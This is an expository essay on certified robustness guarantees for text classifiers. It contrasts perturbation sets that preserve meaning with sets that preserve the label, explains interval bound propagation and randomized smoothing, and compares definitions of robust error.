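# Same label or same meaning: what text robustness guarantees should hold constant

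## What does a robustness guarantee for a text classifier promise?

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels, a newsroom's topic sorter may have twenty, and a sentiment classifier marks film reviews as positive or negative. The task consists of the labels and the judgement a competent person would use to apply them. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn their task from labelled examples, and they usually label new texts of the same kind correctly.

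Text classifiers can also fail when a single word changes. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a network on IMDB film reviews. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

A robustness guarantee proves that no change in a given set will cause such a failure on a given text. Testing can't prove this, because a stronger attack might find a harmful rewording that earlier attacks missed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had looked sound in tests.

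Take a one-line film review: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." Call it x. The task is to label reviews positive or negative, and the true label of x, written y, is positive. Suppose that the allowed changes are swaps from short lists: "plot" or "story"; "thin", "slim" or "slight"; "acting" or "performance"; "superb", "excellent" or "splendid". Every combination counts, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 texts, the original among them. These 36 texts are the perturbation set of x, written S(x): the set of altered versions over which the guarantee holds. If f is the classifier, a certificate for x is a proof that

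f(x') = y for all x' in S(x).

The condition, which *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) states in nearly the same symbols, requires the classifier's answer to stay the same and to be correct. A classifier that wrongly marks all 36 versions as negative is perfectly stable but does not get a certificate.

Each certificate applies to one text, so researchers evaluate a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test texts that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate. A certified accuracy of 74% means that 74 out of every 100 test texts have a proof, each for its own S(x). For each of the other 26, the classifier may be wrong on the original text, wrong on some variant, or right on all of them even though the proof method failed to show it.

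### Why nobody tries every variant

A computer can quickly run a classifier on 36 reviews, but the number of variants multiplies with each replaceable word. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) consider the short sentence "you've seen them a million times". If up to three characters may be replaced by neighbouring ones on the keyboard, the sentence has 2,951 variants, which is still feasible to check. But under the word lists of Jia and colleagues, a full-length IMDB review has a median of 10^31 allowed variants, and the largest count is 10^271. At a billion texts a second, checking the median review would take more than twenty thousand times the age of the universe.

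So a proof has to cover all the variants without visiting them. Two methods dominate for text.

### Interval bound propagation

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and passes these numbers through a series of layers. The last layer gives each label a score, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. In 2019, Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both applied interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition, to text. It replaces each number in the computation with two numbers, the lowest and highest values that any allowed variant of the text could produce at that point.

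Here is one step with invented figures. Let the word vectors have two numbers each: (0.9, 0.2) for "superb", (0.8, 0.4) for "excellent", (0.7, 0.1) for "splendid". Whichever word stands in the review, the first number lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. These ranges form a box around the three words. Now let the next layer compute twice the first number minus the second. Its highest possible value pairs the highest first number with the lowest second one, 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Its lowest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give the general rule for a layer with weights W and constant b, when its inputs lie between l and u:

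lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Between such layers the network usually applies a simple increasing function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero, and there it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range. At the last layer one compares scores. If the lowest possible score for "positive" is above the highest possible score for "negative", no variant can flip the answer, and x has its certificate. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

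The bounds this method computes are wider than necessary. In the example, the three real words give 1.6, 1.2 and 1.3, so the true range is 1.2 to 1.6, but the method reports 1.0 to 1.7. The extra width comes from points in the box, such as (0.9, 0.1), that don't correspond to any word, and it tends to grow from layer to layer. Every real variant still lies inside the bounds, so a certificate is never false. But a refusal to certify is only weak evidence that the classifier isn't robust, because the extra width alone can cause it. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative and contrast them with exact methods, which always determine whether the classifier is robust around an input but which, at the time, nobody had scaled beyond networks of moderate size.

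A box can also be much too large from the start. If S(x) allows only three typos, a box around every character also includes texts with a typo in every position. Huang and colleagues therefore start with a tighter shape. They take the smallest convex body containing the original and its single-typo variants, scale it to the permitted number of typos, and switch to boxes only after the first layer.

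Training makes the method useful in practice. When Jia and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, interval bounds certified 0.1% of test reviews. They then trained the same kind of network to keep its worst-case bound low, and certified accuracy rose to 74.2%. Their strongest search for harmful rewordings left this network correct on 75.0%, so the true figure for those reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places the technique at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training.

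### Randomised smoothing

The other method doesn't need access to the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues developed its standard version for images, which adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each label comes up.

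Faint noise can't be added to words, so Ye and colleagues use random swaps. They give each word a list of up to 100 related words, usually longer than its list in S(x), and make copies of the review by replacing each word with a random entry from its list of related words. The classifier f labels every copy, and a new, "smoothed" classifier returns the majority label. The copies are used to prove the guarantee, which still covers only the texts in S(x).

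A majority over scrambled copies can prove something about "splendid" because "splendid" and "superb" share most of their related words, so most scrambled copies of one version could also have come from the other. Suppose that for each of the four replaceable words, the lists of any two permitted versions overlap by at least 95%. Then the share of copies with a given label can differ between x and any x' in S(x) by at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. In the worst case, the leading label loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so a certificate requires a lead of more than about 0.37. If 80% of the copies of the review come out positive and 20% negative, the lead is 0.60 and the certificate holds. At 65% to 35%, the lead is only 0.30 and the certificate fails, though the smoothed classifier may well be stable there too.

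Nobody can run all possible copies, so the shares are estimated from a sample and the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. Ye and colleagues mention a 1% error level as an example; Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give 0.01% as the typical risk of a false certificate from a probabilistic method. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which takes the majority vote, so it doesn't apply if plain f is deployed instead.

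The length of the lists needs tuning. With 20 related words per list, a network from Ye and colleagues classified 88.5% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 65.6%. With 100 words, certified accuracy rose to 81.2% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With 1,000, both figures dropped below 68% because the copies kept too little of the review. But the method works on models of any design. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, a large pretrained language model that interval methods couldn't handle at the time. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to current large language models by masking words, filling the gaps with near-synonyms and discarding copies whose meaning has changed.

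### Three sets of texts

Both methods take S(x) as given. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which covers a related guarantee for similarity scores between texts, describes verification as "purely arithmetic once the family is fixed". The same holds for classifiers. Whoever writes the word lists decides what the proof covers, and the verification can't show whether they chose well.

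Judging the choice requires a standard outside the classifier. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a labelling oracle, O, an idealised human judgement that gives every input its true label for the task or rejects it as having no label. The paper defines the oracle for images, where a scribble that is not a digit belongs to the "garbage class". Texts need such a class too. "The plot is thin but the soil is superb" differs from the film review by one word, but a person sorting film reviews would reject it as a remark about land. In experiments, Tramèr and colleagues approximated the oracle with a panel of people and accepted a new label only when more than 70% agreed.

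With the oracle in place, there are three sets to keep apart:

- S(x), the perturbation set: the altered versions of x that the proof covers.
- M(x), the meaning-preserving set: all texts that mean the same as x, if that relation is determinate (philosophers have long doubted that it is).
- L(x), the label-preserving set: all texts to which O gives the same label as x for the task in question.

"The music is wonderful" belongs to L(x) because it is also a positive review, but it clearly doesn't belong to M(x). Only L(x) depends on the task. If the task were to find reviews that mention the actors, L(x) would change and M(x) would not. S(x) is whatever set someone has specified.

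### One kind of set, several descriptions

Researchers define the set of texts that a guarantee covers in much the same way. They list near neighbours for each word and allow any combination of these substitutions. They agree less about what stays constant across the set.

Jia and colleagues call their swaps "label-preserving", and chose the lists so that an altered text would probably be grammatical and keep its label. Ye and colleagues expect every text in the set to have "the same semantic meaning" for human readers. Both papers take their attack from the same 2018 work by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, so they are describing closely related sets in different terms. Huang and colleagues write of "semantically invariant" changes. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) define their set "to ensure semantic consistency",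 and in *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) repeat the definition with "preserve" in place of "ensure". The wording in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) could refer to either label or meaning, since it requires preserving semantics "according to the task".

"Label-preserving" means that S(x) lies inside L(x), while "same meaning" means that it lies inside M(x). These are different claims, and a certificate proves neither. The formula requires the output y for every x' in S(x), which is correct only if the oracle would also give y to all of those texts. Tramèr and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for images, but papers on text mostly just imply it with an adjective such as "label-preserving".

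The set of texts a guarantee covers can be completely different from what its adjective suggests. Wang and colleagues introduce their work with "meaning-preserving" changes such as synonym swaps, but their formal guarantee covers every text that differs from the original in at most d words, whatever the new words are. For d = 1, that includes "The plot is thin but the acting is dreadful." Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't use synonyms and instead allow any k insertions, deletions or replacements of characters. They certify 38.8% of texts in a news-topic collection for one such edit and 13.9% for two. Their set is exact and easy to compute, but its definition doesn't refer to meanings or labels.

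Any S(x) that a computer can handle stands in for something else. If it stands in for M(x), the classifier provably keeps its prediction under rewording, whatever the task. If it stands in for L(x), the classifier provably keeps its prediction under any change that leaves a positive review positive, even one that makes the review about the music instead of the acting. Which of the two should S(x) stand in for?

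## When do "same meaning" and "same label" allow different changes?

The choice between M(x) and L(x) matters only for texts that lie in one set but not the other. To find them, take a text and an altered version and ask two things. Does the new version mean the same? Would the oracle give it the same label? The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) keeps these questions apart, since an edit that changes the meaning can either keep the label or change it. Here is a pair for each combination of answers:

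| | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | Sentiment: "The acting is superb." / "The acting is excellent." | Period of English: "Why did he leave?" / "Wherefore did he leave?" |
| **Meaning changed** | Sentiment: "Olivia Colman is superb." / "Emma Thompson is superb." | Sentiment: "The acting is superb." / "The acting is dreadful." |

Both targets allow "excellent" and rule out "dreadful". Only L(x) allows the actor's name, and only M(x) allows "wherefore".

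Replacing Colman's name with Thompson's changes who gets the praise, so the two sentences differ in meaning, but a person sorting reviews would call both positive. A guarantee over M(x) doesn't cover this swap. A classifier could be certified for every rewording of the Colman review and still label the Thompson version negative.

Two answers to a question can also share a label but differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) pairs the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a system might answer "Charles Darwin" or give a full sentence that adds the year 1859. Both are correct, so a grader would give them the same label. But a common test for whether two texts mean the same thing requires each to follow from the other, and the year doesn't follow from the name. A model that estimates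 whether one text follows from another gave the 1,000 pairs an average score of only 0.291 out of 1.

### Labels that depend on form

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the "wherefore" case in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They hold that the correct output normally stays the same as long as the meaning does, and offer telling Modern from Early Modern English as an imaginable exception. Such exceptions are fairly common in practice, because people also classify texts by formality, reading level, author and offensiveness.

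*German4All* (Anschütz, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite more than 25,000 German Wikipedia paragraphs at five reading levels, from easy language for people with reading difficulties to academic prose. In the easiest version of a paragraph about the Grammy Awards, another album "won", while in the hardest the accolade was "ultimately bestowed upon" it. The label changes from 1 to 5 and the facts stay nearly the same, though the easiest version leaves out the year. When 16 native speakers compared a sample of rewrites with the originals, they found the content best preserved at levels 3 and 4 and most often lost at levels 1 and 2. Most of the originals were already between levels 3 and 4, so the meaning was best preserved in rewrites that changed the reading level least.

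Authorship is less clear-cut because the label can refer to a text's style or to its writer. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) surveys methods that hide a writer's identity by replacing words with synonyms. One of them looks up a word's five nearest neighbours and picks the sequence to which a language model trained on Shakespeare's sonnets assigns the highest probability. Such swaps can change the label if it identifies whose style the text is in. But if it identifies who wrote the text, the correct label stays the same, and a guarantee should cover these swaps as attacks.

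The best evidence comes from toxicity datasets, because people have checked meaning and label separately. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Russian dataset for which one group of annotators rewrote toxic posts politely, a second checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning, and a third checked that they were no longer toxic. The organisers kept only the pairs that passed both checks with at least 90% agreement. The English *ParaDetox Dataset* was also built in three steps and contains 19,766 polite rewrites of 11,939 toxic sentences.

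It also comes with sentences that annotators marked "cannot rewrite". A rude remark about a dull film can be made polite without changing its meaning, but a threat probably can't. So toxicity depends on wording in some sentences and on content in others. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) draws the same distinction by leaving out sentences whose toxicity comes from hate or personal attack.

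Replacing a slur with the neutral word for the same group is a harder case. Both words refer to the same people, so the label changes from offensive to acceptable while the reported facts stay the same. But some philosophers count the contempt as part of a slur's meaning, and on their view the meaning changes too.

### When M(x) lies inside L(x)

There is an exact condition for when synonyms are safe: M(x) lies inside L(x) for every text x exactly when the label depends on meaning alone. Write m(x) for the meaning of x. The label depends on meaning alone if there is some rule g that turns meanings into labels, so that

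O(x) = g(m(x)) for every x.

The proof assumes that each text has one determinate meaning, so that M(x) contains exactly the texts x' with m(x') = m(x). It also treats rejection by the oracle as another label.

If such a rule g exists, then any x' in M(x) has m(x') = m(x). Therefore O(x') = g(m(x')) = g(m(x)) = O(x), so x' is in L(x).

For the other direction, suppose that M(x) lies inside L(x) for every x. We can define g by picking, for each meaning, any text x that has it and letting g return that text's label. The choice of text doesn't matter, because any other text with the same meaning is in M(x), and therefore in L(x), so it has the same label. Hence O(x) = g(m(x)) for every x, and the label depends only on meaning.

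The proof mostly unpacks the definitions, but it gives designers a practical test, since a single pair of texts with the same meaning and different labels breaks the inclusion. For a task like dating English prose, even a perfect list of synonyms would be the wrong S(x), because a certificate would then prove that the classifier ignores the difference between "why" and "wherefore", which it was built to detect. The inclusion comes much closer to holding for sentiment, but only if the texts are limited to languages that the oracle reads. A German translation of a positive review means the same as the original, but an oracle that reads only English would reject it.

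The reverse inclusion is hopeless for any ordinary task. L(x) could lie inside M(x) only if all positive reviews meant the same thing.

One pair of sentences shows how much L(x) depends on the task. Let x be "Two idiots wrote this superb comedy" and x' be "Two students wrote this superb comedy". The inference task in the table asks whether "Students wrote this comedy" follows from the input sentence.

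| Task | Label of x | Label of x' | Is x' in L(x)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive | positive | yes |
| Topic | film | film | yes |
| Inference | undecided | follows | no |
| Toxicity | toxic | not toxic | no |

If the second sentence were "Somebody wrote this comedy", the inference label would be "follows" for both x and x', and x' would be back in L(x). So the label-preserving set can depend on the rest of the input as well as on the task.

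M(x) is supposed to give the same answer for all four tasks, and here it does, because the sentences differ in meaning whatever the task. In other cases the answer depends on how strict the standard of sameness is. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning, but notes that some pairs are paraphrases only in some contexts. The short and long answers about Darwin differ in meaning by the two-way test, but someone who only wants the author's name might say they mean the same thing. Philosophers have even stricter tests, such as whether two words can replace each other in a report of what somebody believes. M(x) is therefore the same for every task only once someone has fixed the standard of sameness.

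### Chains of similar words

Having the same label is transitive because the oracle gives each text one label. If x has the same label as x', and x' has the same label as x'', then x has the same label as x''. A sentiment task therefore sorts all texts into three classes: positive, negative and rejected. We need only one judgement per text to tell which texts share a label, so with 1,000 labels we can compare all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 texts.

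Sameness of meaning is transitive too, if it is determinate. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves this for the relation "one text is true if and only if the other is". But no certificate uses sameness of meaning directly. The word lists use similarity, which isn't transitive. If three words lie on a line at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and words at most 0.5 apart count as similar, then the middle word is similar to both of the others, but they aren't similar to each other. In a film review, one might replace "superb" with "good", then "decent", "mediocre" and finally "poor", without any single step looking large.

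Jia and colleagues tested how far such chains reach. They gave each word at most eight neighbours, chosen from the words closest to it in a space of word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. They asked whether a simpler defence would work, one that puts all words linked through neighbours into the same class and gives each class a single vector. The network could then never react to a swap, so interval bounds would be unnecessary. But 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the network could not have told praise from blame. Another 24,389 words had no neighbours at all, so the defence would have done nothing for nearly half of the vocabulary.

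A neighbour list does not define synonymy, because if every word meant the same as its neighbours, "excellent" would mean the same as "terrible".

The result also rules out the weaker claim that every neighbour swap keeps the label. Suppose we replace the last word of "The acting is excellent" with one neighbour after another until it is "terrible". If every step kept the label, the last sentence would have the same label as the first. At least one step must therefore change the label or produce a sentence the oracle rejects. If two neighbouring texts have different true labels, they can't both have certificates over these lists, because each certificate would require the classifier to give both texts the true label of the text it certifies. No classifier could have a certificate for every text on that chain.

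This argument applies to the raw lists. At test time, Jia and colleagues remove swaps that make the text much less likely according to a language model. They also allow only one swap per word, starting from the original text, because replacing the same word repeatedly leads to what they call "semantic drift". These rules keep S(x) close to x and may remove the step that changes the label, but they don't guarantee that it is removed.

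Some links in such chains are bad. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists neighbours of "team" in a space of the same kind, and they include "chore" and "computer" as well as "squad" and "group". Better lists wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because human judgements of sameness can also break transitivity. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, assumed that paraphrase is transitive and looked for violations among some 400,000 question pairs from Quora. They found 90 pairs that annotators had marked as different even though a chain of pairs marked as the same connected the two questions. They treated the "different" labels as mistakes and reversed them. But for one of these pairs, "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?", the annotators were surely right and some link in the chain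 was wrong. Ninety is a small share of the collection, but a violation can be found only if annotators happened to label both the links in the chain and the pair formed by its two ends.

Keeping the classes while avoiding the giant one requires separating some neighbours, because any grouping that keeps every word with all its neighbours must include the whole chain. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. They go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word down and give each word the code of its nearest neighbour that already has one, or a new code if there is none. Two neighbours that have already received different codes keep them. They settled on at most ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5, and warn that larger values include words that aren't close synonyms.

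Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, measured how much accuracy is lost with the giant classes, using typos instead of synonyms. They first merged all words connected by chains of shared typos, which put "at" and "about" in one class although no single typo could come from both. A version of BERT trained on these classes averaged 72.7% accuracy on unaltered texts across six tasks, compared with 86.2% for ordinary BERT. Smaller classes, which separate some words that share a typo, raised this to 76.1%. They also slightly raised accuracy under the worst allowed typos, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so the larger classes had discarded information without making the model more robust.

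### Reuse or fit

The same experiment shows why M(x) is attractive. Jones and colleagues built one set of classes and used it for all six tasks, so they had to do most of the work on robustness only once. Typos suit this approach because few tasks depend on them. In general, though, anything meant for reuse has to preserve every distinction that a later task might need. The authors illustrate this difficulty with two tasks about whole numbers, finding the remainder after division by 2 and after division by 3. The numbers 2 and 6 can share a code in the first task, because both leave 0, but not in the second, because 2 leaves 2 and 6 leaves 0.

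If meanings are determinate, M(x) is the largest set that is safe to reuse for every task whose label depends on meaning alone. The inclusion result shows that it is safe for all these tasks. It can't be larger, because any text x' outside M(x) gets a different label from x on the task "does this text mean the same as x?" A supplier who doesn't know what its customers will classify therefore has good reason to aim for M(x), as long as none of them classifies texts by form.

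When the task is known, a guarantee that covers only changes that preserve meaning leaves out many other changes that shouldn't affect the output. For example, a classifier that sorts film reviews by sentiment doesn't need to react to the actor's name, the title or the year of release, so all of these can vary within L(x), the set of texts with the same label as x. For a task about form, only L(x) gives the right answers, not the set of texts with the same meaning.

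Checking that a change preserves the label takes separate work for each task. According to *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022), general similarity filters often let through changes that flip the label for human readers, because they don't protect the content that the classes depend on, such as sentiment. The paper instead uses a filter with a language model for each class, which accepts a new phrase only if it is sufficiently more likely under the original class than under the others. Human judges found that this kept the label more often than the rival methods did. But a filter for positive and negative reviews can't sort news by topic, so each new task needs its own language models and labelled texts to train them on.

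## Can the label define the allowed changes before the task is solved?

Once the task is known, S(x) would ideally be all of L(x), but a verifier needs a description of L(x) to prove a guarantee over it. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", L(x) contains exactly the texts that a competent reader would call positive. A program that could decide whether a text belongs to this set would detect positive reviews perfectly, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

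The guarantee itself would also amount to a solved task, because correctness and stability over L(x) are equivalent to perfect accuracy on x's class. Suppose that f has a certificate over L(a) for a positive review a, and another over L(b) for a negative review b. Together they prove that f answers "positive" on every positive text and "negative" on every negative one, so f(x') = O(x') for every text x' that the oracle doesn't reject. A newsroom classifier with twenty topics would need twenty certificates for the same proof. A single mistake on any positive text, however different from a, rules out a certificate over L(a).

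A guarantee over M(x), the set of texts that mean the same as x, doesn't have this problem, because a test for sameness of meaning wouldn't be enough to label most texts. Someone could use it to recognise every text that means the same as "The acting is superb", but not to label "The music is wonderful", which means something else.

### Distances that respect the label

In practice, researchers often replace L(x) with a neighbourhood, meaning all texts within some distance of x. Tramèr and colleagues worked out what this distance would have to be like. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every text with the same label as x is closer to x than every text with a different label:

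dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

If the inequality fails for even one such triple of texts, there is distance-oracle misalignment. Tramèr and colleagues had images in mind, but their definition allows any measure of similarity. For text, one could count the words that differ. This distance is misaligned, because "The story is slight but the performance is excellent" differs from the review in four words and is still positive, while "The plot is thin but the acting is dreadful" differs in one word and is negative.

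The distance from x to the nearest text with a different label is

ε*(x) = min dist(x, x') over all x' with O(x') ≠ O(x) and O(x') not a rejection.

For the review, ε*(x) = 1 because the change to "dreadful" reverses the correct label. A guarantee with a radius below 1 covers only the review itself, so the classifier may still mislabel the version with four synonyms, which would be excessive sensitivity. A guarantee with a radius of 1 or more also covers the "dreadful" version, and the classifier can satisfy it only by calling that version positive, which is excessive invariance. No radius avoids both problems. A different classifier or proof method wouldn't help, since the argument depends only on the distance and the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues later exploited this problem against image classifiers with valid certificates.

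Lemma 4 in the same paper states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier for the task. This applies to any aligned distance that might replace the crude method of counting words, including one learned from data. With an aligned distance, we could label any new review using one labelled text per class, say "The music is wonderful" (positive) and "The jokes are stale" (negative). We would measure the review's distance to both and copy the label of the nearer one. Alignment puts each review nearer to the example that shares its label, so the copied label is always right. The published proof is longer and uses infinite sequences of inputs, but the result follows directly from the definition.

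Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two texts with the same label and to 1 for two texts with different labels.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment, but a distance that is nearly aligned also gives a good classifier. Suppose we draw a review at random, then one positive and one negative example. If the distance puts the review nearer to the example with its own label in 95% of such draws, then copying the nearer example's label is right 95% of the time.

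A model could also supply the labels in place of the oracle. If that model is f itself, S(x) consists of the texts on which f gives the same answer as on x. Since f is stable over that set by construction, a proof of stability would be worthless. If the model is another classifier g, the proof covers the texts that g puts in the same class as x, including those g misclassifies. The filter in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, which compares how likely a phrase is under each class, serves as such a g.

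### Is "same label?" an easier question?

Comparing two texts might seem easier than labelling either one. A proofreader who sees only one sentence of a review can tell that changing "movie" to "film" won't affect the verdict, even without knowing the verdict.

But this doesn't hold for arbitrary pairs of texts, because a judge who can always tell whether two texts share a label can also label texts, given one labelled example per class. With only two classes, a single example is enough. If the judge has one positive review, any other review is positive if the judge answers "same" and negative if the judge answers "different". For twenty topics, one labelled article per topic and at most nineteen comparisons are enough to label any article on one of these topics.

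It doesn't help much to ask only about pairs that differ in one word, as long as the judge must always answer. Take these four sentences:

1. "The acting is superb."
2. "The acting is dreadful."
3. "The music is dreadful."
4. "The music is wonderful."

Going down the list, the judge answers "different", "same", "different". There are only two labels, so the two changes cancel out and the last sentence has the same label as the first. A judge that can assess one-word changes can therefore label any review that such a chain connects to a labelled example, provided that the oracle doesn't reject any text in the chain.

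A proofreader can approve changing "movie" to "film" and decline to answer about changing "thin" to "slight". If every approved change preserves the label, the approved changes form a set S(x) that contains only some of L(x), the set of all label-preserving changes. Nobody has to solve the task to write S(x) down. At best, a list of "label-preserving" swaps is a set like S(x). It leaves out the rest of L(x), where the classifier may still be excessively sensitive.

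We can also get labels without asking the oracle by assuming something about the rule behind them. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) assume that the true rule belongs to a known family, and they trust a label only where all rules in the family that fit the labelled examples agree. Suppose we knew that a review is positive exactly when it contains at least k words from a fixed list of praise, but didn't know k. If a review with three such words is labelled positive and a review with one is labelled negative, k must be 2 or 3. We can then be sure of the label of every review except those with exactly two words from the list. A review with five would certainly stay positive if it lost any two of them.

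So the label can define the allowed changes in advance if we know enough about the form of the answer to specify a family of rules that contains it. But the guarantee fails if the true rule lies outside that family, and nobody can identify a family that is sure to contain a human reader's judgement of sentiment.

### Three definitions of robust error

Without such knowledge, S(x) may contain texts outside L(x), and one has to decide how the classifier should treat them. Researchers have used at least three definitions of an error at x:

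| Definition | The classifier errs at x if some x' in S(x) has |
|---|---|
| Constant | f(x') ≠ O(x) |
| Exact | f(x') ≠ O(x') |
| Restricted | f(x') ≠ O(x') and O(x') = O(x) |

The constant definition requires the classifier to give the original label throughout the neighbourhood, and the certificates for text described so far use this definition. The exact definition requires the classifier to match the oracle on every variant, so its answer must change when the true label does. The restricted definition excludes variants whose true label has changed. The terms "constant" and "exact" come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019), which describes robustness as constant or exact "in the ball", meaning the neighbourhood. Some papers use an even weaker condition that compares f(x') only with f(x). Under this condition, as Balcan and colleagues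 point out, a classifier that always gives the same answer counts as robust everywhere.

Now let x be "The acting is superb", and let S(x) contain x and four one-word variants. Three are positive: "The acting is excellent", "The acting is splendid" and "The music is superb". The other, "The acting is dreadful", is negative. Here is how three classifiers fare:

| Definition | Perfect classifier | Always-positive classifier | Perfect except that it calls "splendid" negative |
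|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | fails | passes | fails |
| Exact | passes | fails | fails |
| Restricted | passes | passes | fails |

The perfect classifier fails the constant definition because it classifies "dreadful" correctly, while the always-positive classifier passes because it gets that word wrong. All three definitions detect excessive sensitivity, since the classifier that misclassifies "splendid" fails each of them, but only the exact definition also detects excessive invariance.

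Gourdeau and colleagues note that neither the constant nor the exact definition implies the other, and the table shows both directions. In their extreme example, the label depends on whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no entries are "yes". Switching any one of these entries changes the true label, so the true rule itself has an error of 100% under the constant definition. Passing either the constant or the exact definition always implies passing the restricted one. Balcan and colleagues add that all three are equivalent if no permitted change alters the true label of any text in the data. The choice between them therefore matters only when some S(x) contains a text outside L(x), and checking this again requires the oracle.

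Researchers report averages over many texts, and an average can favour an always-positive classifier over the perfect one, even though the always-positive classifier does badly on the negative reviews. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, consider data with just two points that have different labels and lie in each other's neighbourhoods. In a text version, half of the test reviews might read "The acting is superb" and half "The acting is dreadful". Under the constant definition, the perfect classifier is robust on none of them, while the always-positive classifier is robust on half, which is the best possible score here. They also construct data in which a radius even slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one give different labels to half of the inputs.

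### Why the constant definition is so common

The constant definition needs only one human label per test text, which the dataset already supplies. The exact definition needs a label for every variant of the text, and a film review has far too many variants for people to label. For finite input spaces, Gourdeau and colleagues note that a learner could compute the exact error by querying the oracle about new inputs. They still prefer the exact definition, because an attack should count as successful when the model's label differs from the true one. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the exact definition is still studied much less than the constant one.

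Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, also prefer the exact definition. They accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when nobody knows the true labels of the altered inputs, but they want to keep the definition separate from the method of estimating it. The approximation can be poor. They study rules of the form "positive if and only if all of these features are present", where each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. Suppose the true rule requires two features, and a learner has learned a rule that requires those two and eighteen others.

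A random input lacks about half of the twenty features, so it takes about ten changes on average before the learned rule changes its answer. The rule looks very stable if we measure robustness by changes in the answer, and the constant definition gives a similar figure. But Diochnos and colleagues prove a bound for the exact definition which implies that, on average, at most three changes are enough to reach an input that the rule gets wrong. Adding the two features that matter makes the input positive, but the learned rule usually still answers "negative" because other features it requires are missing, so most of its measured robustness is excessive invariance. Diochnos and colleagues report that Find-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces overlong rules like this for many targets.

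### Leaving out the changes that alter the label

The restricted definition came out of a dispute over whether a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Several papers had argued that none can. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) objected that people are both, and blamed the constant definition for penalising classifiers that correctly change their answer. They count a change to the input as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human reader, gives the old and new inputs the same label and the model goes from right to wrong. If the model was already wrong about the original, they count the mistake as an ordinary error.

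This definition removes the conflict. Suggala and colleagues use a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error as the reference, and prove that minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial error still gives a classifier with that lowest ordinary error. Under the constant definition, their result also requires that the best label almost never change within the permitted distance of an input. Replacing a single word, such as "superb" with "dreadful", can break this condition.

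But the always-positive classifier also satisfies the restricted definition at "The acting is superb". The combined objective would penalize its mistake on "The acting is dreadful" through the ordinary error if such sentences occur in the data. The theorem does not constrain the classifier's answer on inputs that never occur there, and an attacker can write such inputs.

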